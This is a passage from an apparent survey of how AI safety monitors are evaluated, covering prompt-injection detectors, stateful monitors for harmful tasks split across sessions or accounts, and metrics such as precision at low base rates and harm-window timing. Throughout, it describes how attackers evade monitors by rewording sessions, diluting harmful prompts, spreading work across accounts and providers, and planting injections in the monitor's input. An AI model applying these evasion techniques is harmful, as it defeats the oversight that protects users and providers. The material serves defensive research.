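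A classifier on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where training and test texts come from the same datasets. When Fomin instead left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on that dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the share of pairs in which a benign text scored above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

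Results on individual datasets were erratic. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool outputs, the classifier on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of them, while the one on Qwen3.5 2B caught none.

The drop may be partly because a classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign. If all the business emails in the training data are harmless, a classifier can label them correctly from their format alone. Fomin showed that a classifier could identify which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. But when he removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC barely changed, so he doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop. His AUC calculation may also contribute, because it combines scores from separately trained classifiers, and those scores may be on different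 scales.

Fomin mainly tested classifiers he had trained himself. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that other people had released, using the tool outputs an agent would receive. He first ran the correct tool calls for all 97 AgentDojo tasks in a clean environment, without a language model, which gave him 339 outputs that were certain to be benign. Then he planted instructions in the environment and made the same calls again. If an output differed from its clean version, he labelled it injected. Because the injected outputs are matched to clean ones, a detector can't score well just by recognising the type of document.

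Liu did the same with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, and compared both sets with BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The table shows the share of injected texts that selected detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
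| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, missed almost every attack on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between detectors' scores on the two benchmarks was 0.01, which is practically zero. Even between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which both consist of agents' tool outputs, it was only 0.28. With fifteen detectors, that figure is too uncertain to rule out a moderate relationship, but a company choosing a detector by its score on one benchmark could easily choose badly.

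False positives were more predictable. Detectors that flagged many clean outputs on AgentDojo also tended to flag many on τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had been updated. A task usually involves several outputs, so these flags would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks. The false-positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict the rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of business emails but 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 67% of τ-bench's.

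Liu attributes the differences in detection to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training set includes 1,116 full BIPIA texts, but none of the attack instructions Liu tested. It also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted InjecAgent's instructions in τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts whose instruction was in its training set and 55.8% of the others, so training on an instruction did not help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar kind of document. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources he searched.

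The explanation is plausible but rests on evidence from two detectors, because too little of the others' training data is public to check. The comparison of seen and unseen instructions also includes only nine unseen ones, and Liu's search could find only exact copies.

Training data can't be the only factor, because scores also varied for two general language models that Liu used as judges without training them on injections. He gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The Qwen2.5 7B judge caught 57% of the injected texts on AgentDojo and 54% on τ-bench, but only 15% on BIPIA. All of AgentDojo's planted goals are actions, while some of BIPIA's only change how the assistant answers the user's question. The judge caught 1% of the injections with goals of that second kind. Liu's prompt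 had asked it about actions and told it not to flag ordinary requests between people. He tried only one prompt, so the judge might have caught more of these attacks with a different one, possibly with more false alarms.

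## Can a monitor catch harm spread over separate sessions?

The monitors tested so far saw at most one session, so they can miss a task whose steps are spread over separate sessions. A stateful monitor can connect these steps because it keeps a memory between sessions. Storing and rereading everything a user has written would take too much storage and compute, so its developers have to decide what to keep.

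### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues tested one such memory on BSD, their benchmark of split biology questions. Without a memory, Llama Guard 3 8B scored an AUC of only 0.60 at distinguishing pieces of BSD questions from pieces of WMDP questions. They counted the WMDP pieces as benign because safety-trained models don't refuse WMDP questions.

The guard did better (AUC 0.71) on jailbreaks, which are prompts that contain a whole harmful question and try to keep the model from refusing it. Brown and colleagues then trained the guard on a fifth of the prompts, which raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only to 0.76 for split questions. This training favours the defender, because real defenders will rarely have examples of the next attack.

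The monitor keeps a separate memory for each user. The trained guard scores every prompt the user sends, in any session, and the memory holds up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones. When a new prompt arrives, a judge reads the kept prompts together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

| Judge | AUC for single prompts | AUC for users, with memory |
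|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more from the memory, probably because it is better at working out what 30 separate prompts have in common. Both results depend on harmful prompts looking at least slightly more suspicious than benign ones. They did in BSD, where GPT-5 declined about half of the smaller questions. If every step looked as harmless as most steps in DecompBench, the monitor would keep a nearly random selection of prompts.

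### What dilution does to precision

A user can also mix harmful prompts with many unrelated benign ones, a tactic known as dilution. This defeats a memory that keeps only the latest 30 prompts, because the benign prompts push the harmful ones out. Keeping the most suspicious prompts instead is meant to prevent this. The table shows precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

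| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision, single prompts | Precision, users with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

Precision collapses for single prompts because benign prompts outnumber harmful ones by more, not because the detector got worse at reading them. A precision of 15.6% when one prompt in ten is harmful implies that the detector flagged about 54% of the benign prompts. With the same false-positive rate and one harmful prompt in 100, precision would be 1.7%, close to the measured 1.5%. Brown and colleagues list false-positive rates beside these figures, but those values are one minus the precision, so they show the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of benign cases flagged.

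With the memory, precision stays between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flagged users are innocent, far too many for automatic blocking. The figures are also puzzlingly steady. The longest history that Brown and colleagues describe is 400 prompts. If one in 4,000 of a user's prompts is harmful, a history of that length has only about a 10% chance of containing any harmful prompts, so no monitor could recognise 90% of such users from what they wrote. Either these runs used much longer histories, or the monitor was flagging nearly everyone and its precision reflects the share of harmful users in the sample. Brown and colleagues call stateful defences promising but conclude that split requests can still often get past them.

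### A benchmark of scattered sessions

Each user in BSD is a randomly drawn set of prompts. Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, instead wrote whole scenarios for CSTM-Bench, the dataset he published in April 2026. In each scenario, an agent has a role, such as customer support or code review, and a written list of things it must never do, which defines what counts as a violation.

In 26 of the 54 scenarios, an attack is spread over several sessions, with about four harmful fragments among about 26 messages. Another 14 contain only ordinary work. The last 14 are also benign but resemble an attack. In some of these, a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval, which the agent's rules allow.

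Azarafrooz compared three monitors, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The *session judge* reads each session alone and flags the scenario if any session breaks the rules.
- The *full-log reader* gets every message from every session, in order, in a single call.
- The *selective reader* gets a ranked selection of up to 50 items, chosen mainly for how unusual they are.

He ran them on two versions of the dataset. For the reworded version, another Claude model took every attack session that the session judge had flagged and tried to rewrite it so that the judge would no longer flag it.

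| Monitor | Recall, original | Recall, reworded | False positives, ordinary work | False positives, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 of 26 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Selective reader | 25 of 26 (96%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The session judge caught every attack in the original version, so each attack contains at least one session that looks harmful by itself. A high score on that version is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can catch harm that appears only when sessions are combined. The judge also flagged 12 of the 28 benign scenarios, partly because one wrong verdict on any session flags the whole scenario.

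The session judge's recall is lower on the reworded version because the wording was selected to get past that judge. The full-log reader's drop from 88% to 50% is more informative because nobody optimised the wording against that reader, although it runs on the same model as the session judge. Lack of space can't explain the drop, since the longest log took up less than 15% of what the model can read at once.

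Azarafrooz gives the number of attacks in which the rewriting succeeded on every flagged session as 14 in some places and 12 in others. Only 12 fits his results, because the judge still flagged 14 of the 26 attacks after the rewriting. Those 12 attacks are the real test of detection across sessions, and readers can score them separately using his lists of missed scenarios.

| Monitor | Caught, of 12 attacks with no suspicious session | Caught, of 14 attacks with at least one |
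|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 0 | 14 |
| Full-log reader | 5 | 8 |
| Selective reader | 6 | 13 |

The selective reader caught six more attacks than the full-log reader. Five of those six are in the right-hand column, where a single session can reveal the attack, so the selective reader's main strength was noticing a suspicious session that the full-log reader had missed among innocent ones. On attacks that can be revealed only by combining sessions, it caught one more than the full-log reader and missed half.

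Azarafrooz attributes the advantage to a smaller input that leaves out most of the benign material. That explanation needs checking, because the attack scenarios contain 22 to 40 messages and the selection has room for 50 items. If each message is one item, every message would fit, and the gain would have to come from the ranking, the merging of similar messages or the prompt, which also differed between the two readers.

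The sample is also small. With 26 attacks, the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 86% for a recall of 73%, and about 32% to 68% for a recall of 50%. Comparing the readers attack by attack gives slightly stronger evidence. On the reworded version, the selective reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. The selective reader's false-positive rate of 21% on attack-like work is based on only 14 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 48%.

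Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as directional. The monitors and the rewriting model are all Claude models, and he did not try to improve the first drafts of their prompts. Because he works for an AI company and argues for the design that performed best, a replication by an outside group using other models would be especially useful.

His overall score doesn't help to rank the monitors. It is

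0.7 × F + 0.3 × S,

where F is the harmonic mean of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, and S is the share of the ranked selection that stays in place from one check to the next. A stable selection saves computing, because the model can reuse earlier work. The full-log reader has no selection, so Azarafrooz assigns it a perfect S of 1, while the selective reader's measured S on the original version is 0.44. As a result, the full-log reader has the higher overall score there, 0.868 against 0.775, even though it caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms.

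### Does a new session for every step help the attacker?

Memory across sessions is worth adding only if attackers gain something by starting new ones. The large drop in refusals on DecompBench suggested that they do, but its tasks differed from those in benchmarks that keep the conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared the two conditions on the same two harmful tasks. They wrote a fixed list of steps for each task and gave the steps to nine models in three ways: in one message, in successive messages of one conversation, or in a new session for each step, with only the necessary results carried over.

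Each model attempted each task 20 times in each of the three ways, making 1,080 runs. Isak and Dressman counted a run as successful if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded with one message, 26% with a continuing conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. The share of failures due to refusals fell in the same order, as one would expect if agents refuse less often when they can't see the earlier steps.

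However, spreading out the steps made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Each average has a margin of error of four to five percentage points, which covers only chance variation between runs of the same two tasks. Other tasks, or a stricter rule than half the checklist, could give quite different rates.

### Recording what each user has obtained

Isak and Dressman object to monitor memories that keep only the most suspicious messages. In a well-split task, nobody can say in advance which harmless-looking result will matter. A PDF copy of a planning document is unremarkable until an outsider gets access to its folder, and by then the monitor may have discarded the record of the copy.

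Their own monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user instead of a selection of messages. Experts first break every attack of concern into components. After each session, a language model reads what the agent produced, ignoring the user's requests, and marks which components are present. For session *j*, the result is a row of zeros and ones, vⱼ. The user's record after *n* sessions is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

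where the symbol ∨ ("or") puts a 1 in any position that has a 1 in at least one session. Magnet flags the user once the record contains a set fraction of the components of any attack on the list. This is how it might handle the office leak:

| | Document found | Copy in project folder | Contractor has access | Contractor informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
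| Session 3, unrelated work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Record so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of three components out of four, Magnet would flag the user after session 4. The unrelated session doesn't add to the count, and repeating session 1 wouldn't either. Magnet deliberately ignores the requests, because a user can invent an innocent reason for almost anything. It uses the results instead, since they show what the user now has.

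Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. One judges each session alone, and the other, which they based on Azarafrooz's selective reader, reduces the history to its 20 most suspicious messages. All three monitors used Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same expert list.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
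| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95.5% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 168 harmful and 168 benign scenarios. In such a test, the monitor with no memory of earlier sessions would have caught 75 attacks and raised three false alarms, the monitor with a compressed history would have caught 121 and raised seven, and Magnet would have caught 126 and raised six. Remembering earlier sessions therefore led to at least 46 more attacks being caught. Replacing the compressed history with Magnet's checklist added only five more, which could easily be chance.

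Magnet had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, but not with every number of copies tested. Isak and Dressman added copies of one harmful session to the histories of 100 attacks to see whether they would displace other evidence from the compressed history. With 25 copies, the compressed history's recall was 43% and Magnet's was 66%. With 15 copies, the compressed history did better, at 71% to Magnet's 62%. With no added copies, the compressed history's recall on these 100 attacks was 59%, compared with 72% in the main test. The same monitor's recall therefore varied by more than the gap between the two designs in the main test.

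In Isak and Dressman's results, adding unrelated benign sessions had little effect on any of the three monitors, although their introduction says that it weakened the compressed history. The monitors' stability is compatible with BSD's collapse in precision, because Isak and Dressman counted scenarios, and about half of those were harmful however many benign sessions each one contained. If one user in a thousand were harmful, Magnet, with its apparent false-positive rate of 3.6%, would flag about 48 innocent users for every harmful one it caught.

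The choice of benign scenarios probably helped Magnet too. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the others were failed attacks, which counted as benign because they didn't produce enough of the harmful result. This favors a monitor that counts results over one that flags attempts. Flagging a failed attack is scored as a false positive, even though a provider might well want to know about the attempt.

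### Lists written in advance and records that only grow

Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already broken down into steps. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, which antivirus software uses to recognise known malicious files, and leave the automatic discovery of new attack patterns to future work. Pramod and colleagues, by contrast, assume that nobody can list every harmful intent in advance, and they give their monitors only a general instruction to rate suspicion. That instruction can cover an unforeseen attack, but it doesn't specify which harmless-looking results the monitor should remember for months.

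The checklist also has a weakness that short tests are unlikely to reveal. Because a 1 never turns back into a 0, innocent users collect entries for as long as they use the service. Suppose that an attack has four components, that Magnet flags a user at three, and that each ordinary session has an independent 0.5% chance of adding any given component. Magnet would have flagged about 0.3% of innocent users after 20 sessions and 53% after 200. Deleting old entries would solve this problem, but a patient attacker could then wait for earlier entries to be deleted before continuing.

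### Separate accounts

BSD's memory and Magnet both depend on the provider being able to tell which sessions belong to the same person. An attacker can hide that connection by using several accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that opening accounts takes money and effort, that providers could demand stronger proof of identity, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual.

Those costs don't deter well-funded groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies wanted to copy the model's abilities, not to complete harmful tasks in pieces, but that many accounts would also defeat any memory that treats each account as a separate person. The case also shows that a provider can sometimes link such accounts.

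The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) connects accounts whose users make similar requests. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then groups the request with similar ones from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and looks for a common plan. Most requests never reach that last stage, so about 99% of the traffic has almost no added delay.

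The team hid 50 simulated cyberattacks, each spread over several accounts, among benign conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
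| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Linking accounts helped at both levels of traffic. But the monitor that checked one conversation at a time still caught more than half of the attacks, which means many of the pieces didn't look entirely harmless. Blocking 1.5% of benign conversations also produces many false alarms. If 272 harmful conversations are hidden among 27,200 benign ones, about 400 benign conversations would be interrupted. A real provider would have far more benign traffic for each attack.

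Six testers who knew the system's full design then spent two months trying to defeat it. In 644 sessions they planted text meant to mislead the language model that reads the groups, and the defence caught 82% of those sessions. Like any other agent, a monitor that reads what users write is open to prompt injection, and collecting text from many accounts gives attackers more places to plant instructions. Brown and colleagues conclude that linking accounts helps but doesn't solve the problem.

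### When innocent users ask for the same things

Similar requests are good evidence of a common plan only if innocent users rarely make them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where innocent users make them often. Suppose an attack needs three answers, and innocent users ask for them 10, 40 and 100 times during the same period. If the provider cannot tell the attacker from the innocent users, the way to be sure of stopping the attack while turning away the fewest innocent requests is to block every request for the least requested answer. This turns away 10 innocent requests. If the provider flips a coin to decide whether to block them all, it stops the attack half the time and turns away five innocent requests on average.

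Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better under these conditions. The lowest possible attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the number of innocent requests that the provider is willing to block on average and D is the number of innocent requests for the rarest answer the attack needs. If there are several tasks to protect, D is the sum over all of them. In the example, D is 10. A provider that accepts blocking only 1% of the 150 innocent requests has a B of 1.5, and the attack still succeeds 85% of the time.

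A more capable monitor can't improve on this limit, because it would still have no information about who will combine the answers. A visible difference between accounts does help. If innocent users return through accounts that the provider knows and the attacker's accounts are new, the provider can restrict new accounts with little effect on innocent users. But this works only if the attacker gets a single attempt and can't retry after being blocked.

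The team tested ten monitoring policies on 91 programming tasks, together with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either broke a limit or failed to stop the attacks. In the main test, the attacker succeeded 97.6% of the time against the best policy that stayed within both limits. For comparison, a hypothetical monitor that knew who would receive each answer stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

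These results look much worse than those of the account-linking monitor, largely because the two tests used different benign traffic. The account-linking monitor's benign conversations were general coding and web tasks, which differ from an attack in subject. In the test by Sun and colleagues, most methods separated task-related requests from unrelated traffic very well, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But after the researchers removed a telltale phrase from the innocent requests, no method could tell the attacker's requests from innocent ones for the same code (AUC 0.49 to 0.54).

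Sun and colleagues deliberately made the two kinds of request indistinguishable, so their experiment shows what happens in that case but not how common it is. All their tasks were synthetic programming problems. If a request is rare and specialised, few innocent users may ask for the same thing, in which case D will be small and blocking the request will turn few of them away. The limit is most severe for harms that someone can assemble from everyday requests, such as the office leak.

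An attacker who also spreads the work over several AI companies leaves each company with only part of the evidence. Isak and Dressman suggest that choosing a different model for each step could make attacks more successful, but they didn't test this. Companies would have to share information about their users to close this gap, even if each company could perfectly link the accounts on its own service.

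### The privacy cost of linking sessions

Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts that share payment details, device characteristics or internet addresses. The provider would have to collect and keep this information about all its users, nearly all of whom are innocent. Linking can also mistake several people for one. If fifty consultants share an office connection and the monitor treats them as one person, their unrelated projects may together contain every component of an attack that none of them is planning.

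Anthropic's policy for its most capable models calls for safeguards that work over "a retained window of usage data", because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. But companies that handle confidential material often want zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store their requests.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic backed away from requiring data retention after business customers objected that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. The company said a new system would eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with safeguards against misuse. A checklist like Magnet's could be part of such a system, since a row of zeros and ones reveals much less than a transcript. It would still be a lasting record of suspicion about a named customer,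 and without the transcripts neither the customer nor a reviewer could check whether an entry was correct.

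## Which measures expose a monitor's blind spot, and which hide it?

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of benign steps would interrupt about 40% of benign 50-step tasks if its errors were independent. The real share could be as low as 1%, if all the false flags fall in the same few tasks, or as high as 50%, if no task gets more than one. So a company can't tell how many tasks the monitor would interrupt from the per-step rate alone. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) instead count a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in it. Pramod and colleagues apply the same rule to benign traces.

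Anthropic has published both per-call and per-session figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's auto mode, a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. If errors were independent, 18% of sessions with 50 such calls would contain a false block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at Gusto, one customer, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so the 10% isn't a false-positive rate.

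How disruptive a false alarm is also depends on what happens next. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually finds another way to do its work, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic says the same 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

### When almost every trace is benign

A false-positive rate per task doesn't show how many flags are correct, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer. If 100 out of a million traces are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate catches 95 of them but also flags 99,990 benign traces, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

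Harm may well be this rare. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over five months. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, which is at most one in 10,000, and many of those came from deliberate tests. Alerts aren't the same as harm, and outside customers may misuse agents more often than employees do.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations. In the test sets that mixed benign cases with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share.

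A large share of bad cases in a test set inflates precision. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detecting when agents fail at their tasks. But 87% of the runs were failures, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a precision of 0.87. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

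Low precision can also be mistaken for a high false-positive rate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from common agent monitors concerned safe traces, and calls this a high false-positive rate. These figures are one minus precision. The false-positive rate is the share of safe traces that a monitor flags, which could be much lower.

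Some researchers recalculate precision for a lower rate of harm. *PreAct-Bench* assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses 8.1% for coding agents that depart from their assigned task. Its best monitor, a language model that judges each step in context, has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, which gives a precision of about 60% at that rate of harm. If one trace in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be about 0.2%.

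At that base rate, a monitor with 95% recall would need a false-positive rate below 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct. Published benchmarks are too small to confirm a false-positive rate that low. Pramod and colleagues measure false positives on 525 benign traces, so a monitor that flagged none of them could still plausibly flag up to about 0.6% of benign traces in deployment.

AUC also hides the problem, because it doesn't depend on how common harm is. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that compares an agent's actions with the user's request. They ran it on recorded AgentDojo traces with two language models and calculated its precision for a 2% attack rate.

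| Model running AlignmentCheck | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The two versions have almost the same AUC, but with Llama, reviewers would look at about nine false alarms for every real attack, compared with about two for Claude.

### Why fix the false-positive rate?

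Because F1 includes precision, a change in the share of harmful cases can even reverse a ranking, as in this invented comparison.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if half the traces are harmful | F1 if one in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| B | 70% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Monitor A wins on a balanced benchmark, while monitor B wins on traffic closer to a company's own. Neither monitor has changed.

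Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by using recall at a fixed false-positive limit instead of F1. A company can choose the threshold from benign traffic alone, and the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on the kind of benign traffic it sees. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple classifier that uses an agent's tool calls and general features of its run, such as length. At one threshold, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign traces but 38.7% of benign traces that resemble attacks. If 2% of all traces were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary benign traces and 3.9% with only attack-like ones. Azarafrooz's monitors also flagged more of the attack-like scenarios. A monitor that meets a 10% limit on easy benign tasks could flag several times that share at a company whose ordinary work looks suspicious,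 such as one that tests other firms' security.

### The harm window

Recall at a fixed limit still ignores when the flag comes. In the office leak, a flag on the first request and a flag after the contractor has read the document both count as detection. Pramod and colleagues use three points in each harmful trace to judge the timing:

1. The *evidence onset*, E, is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself.
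2. The *goal onset*, O, is the first message in which the agent commits to the user's final harmful goal.
3. The *execution onset*, X, is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out the goal. If no tool call follows, X is the same as O.

The harm window runs from E to X. If t is the position of the monitor's first flag, the monitor scores 1 on the trace when

E ≤ t ≤ X,

and 0 otherwise. Later flags don't count, since in practice the first one would already have stopped the agent. The *interval score* is the average over all harmful traces.

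In the paper's example, an agent works through a data-theft scheme in 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. It drafts a deceptive email at message 14, but an unsent draft does no harm, so the window isn't open yet. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent commits to the final goal at message 67, and the tool call at message 68 completes the theft. A first flag at message 1 or 14 is early, one at 25 or 68 counts, and one at 71 is late because the data is already gone.

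At any one threshold, recall is the sum of three parts:

recall = early flags + timely flags + late flags.

The table shows the results on decomposed tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The quotation monitor is the two-call method by Arike and colleagues. In the last two columns, a first flag also counts if it comes up to 4 or 16 messages before the window opens.

| Monitor | Recall, any flag | Interval score | With 4 extra messages | With 16 extra messages |
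|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | 78.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 70.1% |
| Whole-history, intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | 43.8% | 76.0% |
| Whole-history, action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 82.8% |
| Quotation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 63.3% | 85.7% |

The intent monitor has the highest recall but the lowest interval score. The quotation monitor has the best timing of the four, but its first flag falls within the window on only about half of the harmful traces. Nearly all of the loss comes from early flags, and late flags never account for more than 3% of harmful traces.

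Much of the intent monitor's low score comes from a small difference in the monitors' design. It judges users' messages as well as the agent's, and it often flags the request just before the agent message that opens the window, which is one message too early to count. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on agent messages, its interval score rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%. The large gap between the two monitors is therefore weak evidence of how well they recognise harm.

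### Is an early flag a mistake?

If a monitor stops the data theft while the agent is still drafting the email, nobody loses any data, so several researchers treat early flags as successes. Chen and colleagues, whose requests Pramod and colleagues used, gave full credit for any flag up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. Schirmer and colleagues measure *detection delay*, the share of an unsafe sequence that has passed when the monitor raises the alarm, and count a shorter delay as better. A monitor that flagged the first message of every harmful trace would get a perfect score on Chen's measure and an almost perfect score on Schirmer's, but an interval score of zero.

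Pramod and colleagues answer that flagging at message 1 would disrupt an agent's work too much. This is only partly convincing, because interrupting a data thief inconveniences no innocent user, and the 10% limit already covers interruptions of benign traces. An early flag is a problem mainly if the work could still have turned out to be innocent. For example, an employee might want the deceptive email for a course on recognising fraud and never send it. The benchmark's benign traces are complete, ordinary tasks, so they provide only a limited test of such cases.

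The table's results with extra messages address the objection more directly. If a flag up to four messages early also counts, the four monitors gain 14 to 27 percentage points and keep the same order. If a flag up to 16 messages early counts, the intent monitor overtakes the per-step monitor. Which of those two is better therefore depends on how early a flag can come and still count as a success for the company.

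Pramod and colleagues also read 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or looking up a target. Two were on actions that already met the definition of harm, so the label had been placed too late. One was plainly unjustified. The sample is small, but it suggests that most early flags respond to something relevant, and that the interval score underestimates how often the monitors detect the plan.

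The case against early flags is stronger in StepShield. Its agents have a legitimate task and depart from it at a particular step, so until then there is nothing to detect. Felicia and colleagues measure the share of detected cases in which the first flag comes at that step or within the next three. A guard with 847 fixed text patterns had 86% recall, but only 23% of its detections met this standard, compared with 24% for flags at random steps. The guard was mostly reacting to ordinary code in traces that happened to go wrong later. For the language-model judge, the share was 89%.

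Felicia and colleagues say that accuracy, recall and F1 can't reveal this difference. That is nearly true of recall, since both monitors score well on it, but their accuracy differs widely. The pattern-based guard was right on only 54% of traces, compared with the judge's 95%. It also flagged 78% of matching traces in which the agent did nothing wrong, so counting false alarms on well-chosen benign traces would have been enough to reject the guard.

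### When the agent declines

Pramod and colleagues built another control from traces that begin harmfully but end without harm. They made three shortened copies of each of 548 harmful traces and gave each copy an added message in which the agent refuses to continue. The refusal comes at the evidence onset in one copy, at the goal onset in another, and somewhere in between in the third.

An agent that refuses at the evidence onset never commits to anything harmful, so Pramod and colleagues count any flag as a false positive. At thresholds that kept false positives on ordinary benign traces within 10%, monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusal traces on most models. With Gemma 4, the per-step monitor flagged 28%, the quotation monitor 38%, the action monitor 47% and the intent monitor 95%.

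Pramod and colleagues conclude that monitors don't understand refusals. The intent monitor's results fit this conclusion, because it gave the refusal message itself a high score. But the per-step and action monitors almost always gave that message the lowest possible score, and had flagged these traces earlier, in the part identical to the harmful version. For these monitors, the control mostly measures the same early flags as the interval score, so the two results aren't independent evidence.

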